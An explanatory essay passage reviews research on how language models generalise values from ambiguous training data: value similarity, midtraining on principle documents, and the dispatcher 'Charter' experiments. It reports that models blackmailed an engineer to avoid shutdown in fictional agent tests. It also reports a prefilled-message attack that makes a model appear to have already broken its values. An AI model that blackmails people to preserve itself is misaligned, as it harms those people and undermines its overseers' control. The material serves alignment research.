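Liu and colleagues tried to predict these tables before training. One method used a standard program to turn a written description of each value into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Another represented each value by the difference between the model's average internal activity on answers that supported the value and on answers that opposed it. Similarity between the written descriptions barely predicted the spread, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on internal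 activity reached 0.45.

The highest correlation a similarity measure could reach was 0.89 rather than 1, because similarity is the same in both directions but the spread of training effects between values isn't. For example, training on patience may promote honesty more than training on honesty promotes patience, and a single similarity score can't reflect both effects. Judging roughly by squared correlations, the best methods account for about a fifth of the variation in rank, while an ideal similarity measure would account for about four fifths.

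The failure of the descriptions suggests that training on a value won't necessarily promote whatever sounds similar. But a program that compares short descriptions is a poor substitute for a careful reader, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether people could do better.

The similarities inside different models agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.84. The models came from two families, so this bias isn't limited to one developer's network. The models may have acquired it from similar pretraining text, though the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of similar designs.

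The same measure also helps predict whether a model will stick to its values under pressure. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a message into the conversation that made the model appear to have already acted against its values, and checked whether it continued that way. Models trained on sets whose values were more alike internally tended to resist better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions of the values was not significantly related to resistance.

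### Writing principles down before fine-tuning

If earlier training affects how a model extends its examples, developers can try to choose that training deliberately. Anthropic took this approach after finding that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). According to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time in this test, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

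Anthropic considered two explanations: its later training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from pretraining and survived. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post on the same work, says that the second is largely responsible. Almost all the alignment training for Claude 4 had consisted of chat, with none of the tool use that agents need. When Anthropic put a smaller model through a scaled-down version of this training, misbehaviour in agent tasks fell only slightly and then levelled off. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, that text determined how the model behaved in agent tasks, which the chat examples had left open.

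Including reasons in training examples seems to help. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary, reports that training on good answers reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent, and training on the same answers with the ethical reasoning included reduced it to 3 per cent. A refusal alone fits many rules, such as "never blackmail an engineer" or "refuse when this looks like a test". If the model also explains that blackmail would harm the engineer, the example fits fewer of them.

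Developers can also put reasons into ordinary documents, such as articles and manuals, and train a model on these between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage called *midtraining*. In 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues proposed *Model Spec midtraining*, which uses this stage to control what a model learns from ambiguous examples. The method is named after the documents in which developers specify how a model should behave. In one of their experiments, a model that learns to recommend cream cheese may be learning to favour affordable things or American things, and the midtraining documents can suggest either reason.

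Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. Documents about affordability might make a model favour affordable things even without the cheese examples, so they measured how much the examples changed a model that had read the documents and subtracted how much the same examples changed a model that hadn't. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the strongest effect for affordability showed none for America. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the original method and ran each condition only once.

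Their own experiment gave a clearer result. A model works as a dispatcher in an invented world and assigns crews to trading voyages. It could follow either of two rules:

- The Coin rule picks the crew with the lowest quote.
- The Charter rule first excludes crews that lack the necessary skills or have already made three voyages that week. It then picks the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for breaking ties. It ignores cost.

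Baines and colleagues midtrained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave both copies the same fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments in which the two rules pick the same crew. On assignments where the rules disagree, the first copy followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time and the second followed the profit rule 92 per cent of the time.

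Models fine-tuned on identical data therefore made opposite choices in cases the data left open, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier. This effect appeared in several larger models, but no amount of midtraining that the researchers tried produced it in the smallest one.

### When a few examples disagree

The effect was easy to reverse. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with assignments in which the rules conflicted and the right answer was the cheaper crew. The copy trained on text about the Charter then followed it only 13 per cent of the time, even though its midtraining had used 190 million tokens of documents.

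The ambiguous examples fit both rules, so they are no evidence for either, however many there are. The other 164 fit only the Coin rule, so a learner that assumes its examples are correct should abandon the Charter. In CoinRun too, varying just 2 per cent of the levels corrected much of the agent's bias. This sensitivity is useful when the unusual examples are right. But raters could easily get 2 per cent of cases wrong, and a few mistakes would then cancel the effect of the documents.

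The reverse change had a smaller effect. With 2 per cent of examples favouring the Charter, the copy trained on text about profit still followed the Coin rule 46 per cent of the time. This difference could arise because networks tend to favour simple functions, and picking the lowest price is a much shorter rule than the Charter. It could also arise because pretraining text describes many people trying to save money.

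Talking to the models wouldn't have revealed the change. After the 164 examples, the copy that had read about the Charter could still recite its clauses and endorsed them about as often as before, but its choices now depended on price. When trained on ambiguous examples alone, it had followed the Charter at a steady rate no matter how much more the Charter's crew cost. After the 164 examples, it followed the Charter less often as the price difference grew.

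Midtraining held up better in a test closer to the blackmail scenario. Baines and colleagues reproduced another of Li and colleagues' experiments, in which a model is trained first on documents about its principles and then on examples of following them. The model misbehaved 6 per cent of the time when acting as an agent. When 2 per cent of the examples violated the principles, the rate rose to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. When 20 per cent of the examples did, the rate reached 67 per cent, the same as for an ordinary model without any of this training.

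The method of later training also matters. Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, using a different model. The documents raised its rate of following the Charter by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they let the model reason in writing before answering, it often discussed the Charter, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether the model could no longer recall some of the rules or could recall them but didn't apply them.

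OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, also found that the effects faded. The researchers trained one model on about 230,000 documents describing AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number describing AI systems that behave badly. They trained a third without such documents. All three models were about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, and were then trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

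On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. But on five of seven chat tests, the model that had read about good behaviour did about as well as the one that had read about bad behaviour. On all seven, both did at least as well as the model that had read no documents. On tests where the models acted as agents, average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid it, but says it has no good explanation.

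These results don't contradict the dispatcher experiment, because OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The later stages therefore contained no examples of good conduct that the documents could help the model interpret, and improving behaviour without such examples is harder. OpenAI also used only one collection of fictional scenarios, and says that other kinds of document might work better.

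### What the documents have to contain

Midtraining would be most useful if a model could learn a principle from documents and follow it in situations that no later example covers. Baines and colleagues tested this by including all seven of the Charter's clauses in the documents but leaving two out of the fine-tuning examples. One model followed the two missing clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained without the documents. In another model, the documents raised the rate only from 26 to 37 per cent. Both models had fully learned the five clauses that appeared in the examples.

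Part of this benefit came from worked cases in the documents, such as an incident report that applies the rules to a particular crew. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions of about the same length, the benefit shrank in both models.

Later examples can even make a model less likely to apply what it learned from documents. In another experiment, the documents described "Python 4", an imaginary programming language with eight unusual rules. After training on them, the largest model used four of the rules on about 75 per cent of the test problems designed for them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples that used only the other four rules, and its use of the first four fell to 50 per cent. In the smallest model, the rate fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Under the size principle, the absence of these rules from the examples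 would count as evidence against using them.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect that AI companies have better methods than the published ones. On the published evidence, midtraining can determine which of two values a model learns when both fit the same examples, at least in simple cases. But it doesn't reliably teach values that the examples omit, or keep its effect when the examples contradict it. Kutasov and colleagues report better results. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in agent tests that training hadn't covered, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

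Choosing a model's bias in this way also requires somebody to write the values down. For the documents about the Charter, Baines and colleagues first wrote out the complete procedure for choosing a crew. Language models turned it into 47,633 manuals, newspaper articles, meeting minutes and other documents. One of these models also rejected any document that misstated the rules or introduced a new reason for choosing a crew. It could do this because the Charter's rules settle every assignment, either with a specific crew or with the result that none qualifies.

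Nobody has a charter like that for human values. Anthropic's constitution is long enough that one group of researchers divided it into 211 separate values, and Liu and colleagues' scenarios show that these can conflict. The value learning described at the outset was supposed to spare programmers from writing everything out. Midtraining doesn't require a complete specification, but how the model handles any case the documents leave open again depends on its inductive bias.

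Documents have one advantage over ratings in that they can describe cases no rater will ever see. A designer who worries about the loophole rule could write stories in which a file assistant, alone and short of disk space, leaves a colleague's folder untouched. But she has to decide how each story ends. She may be sure about the colleague's folder but much less sure what the assistant should do if, at midnight, it finds a file that is quietly publishing the user's passwords. If she wrote only that the assistant does what the user would want, the model would have to infer what that was from whatever it had learned before.
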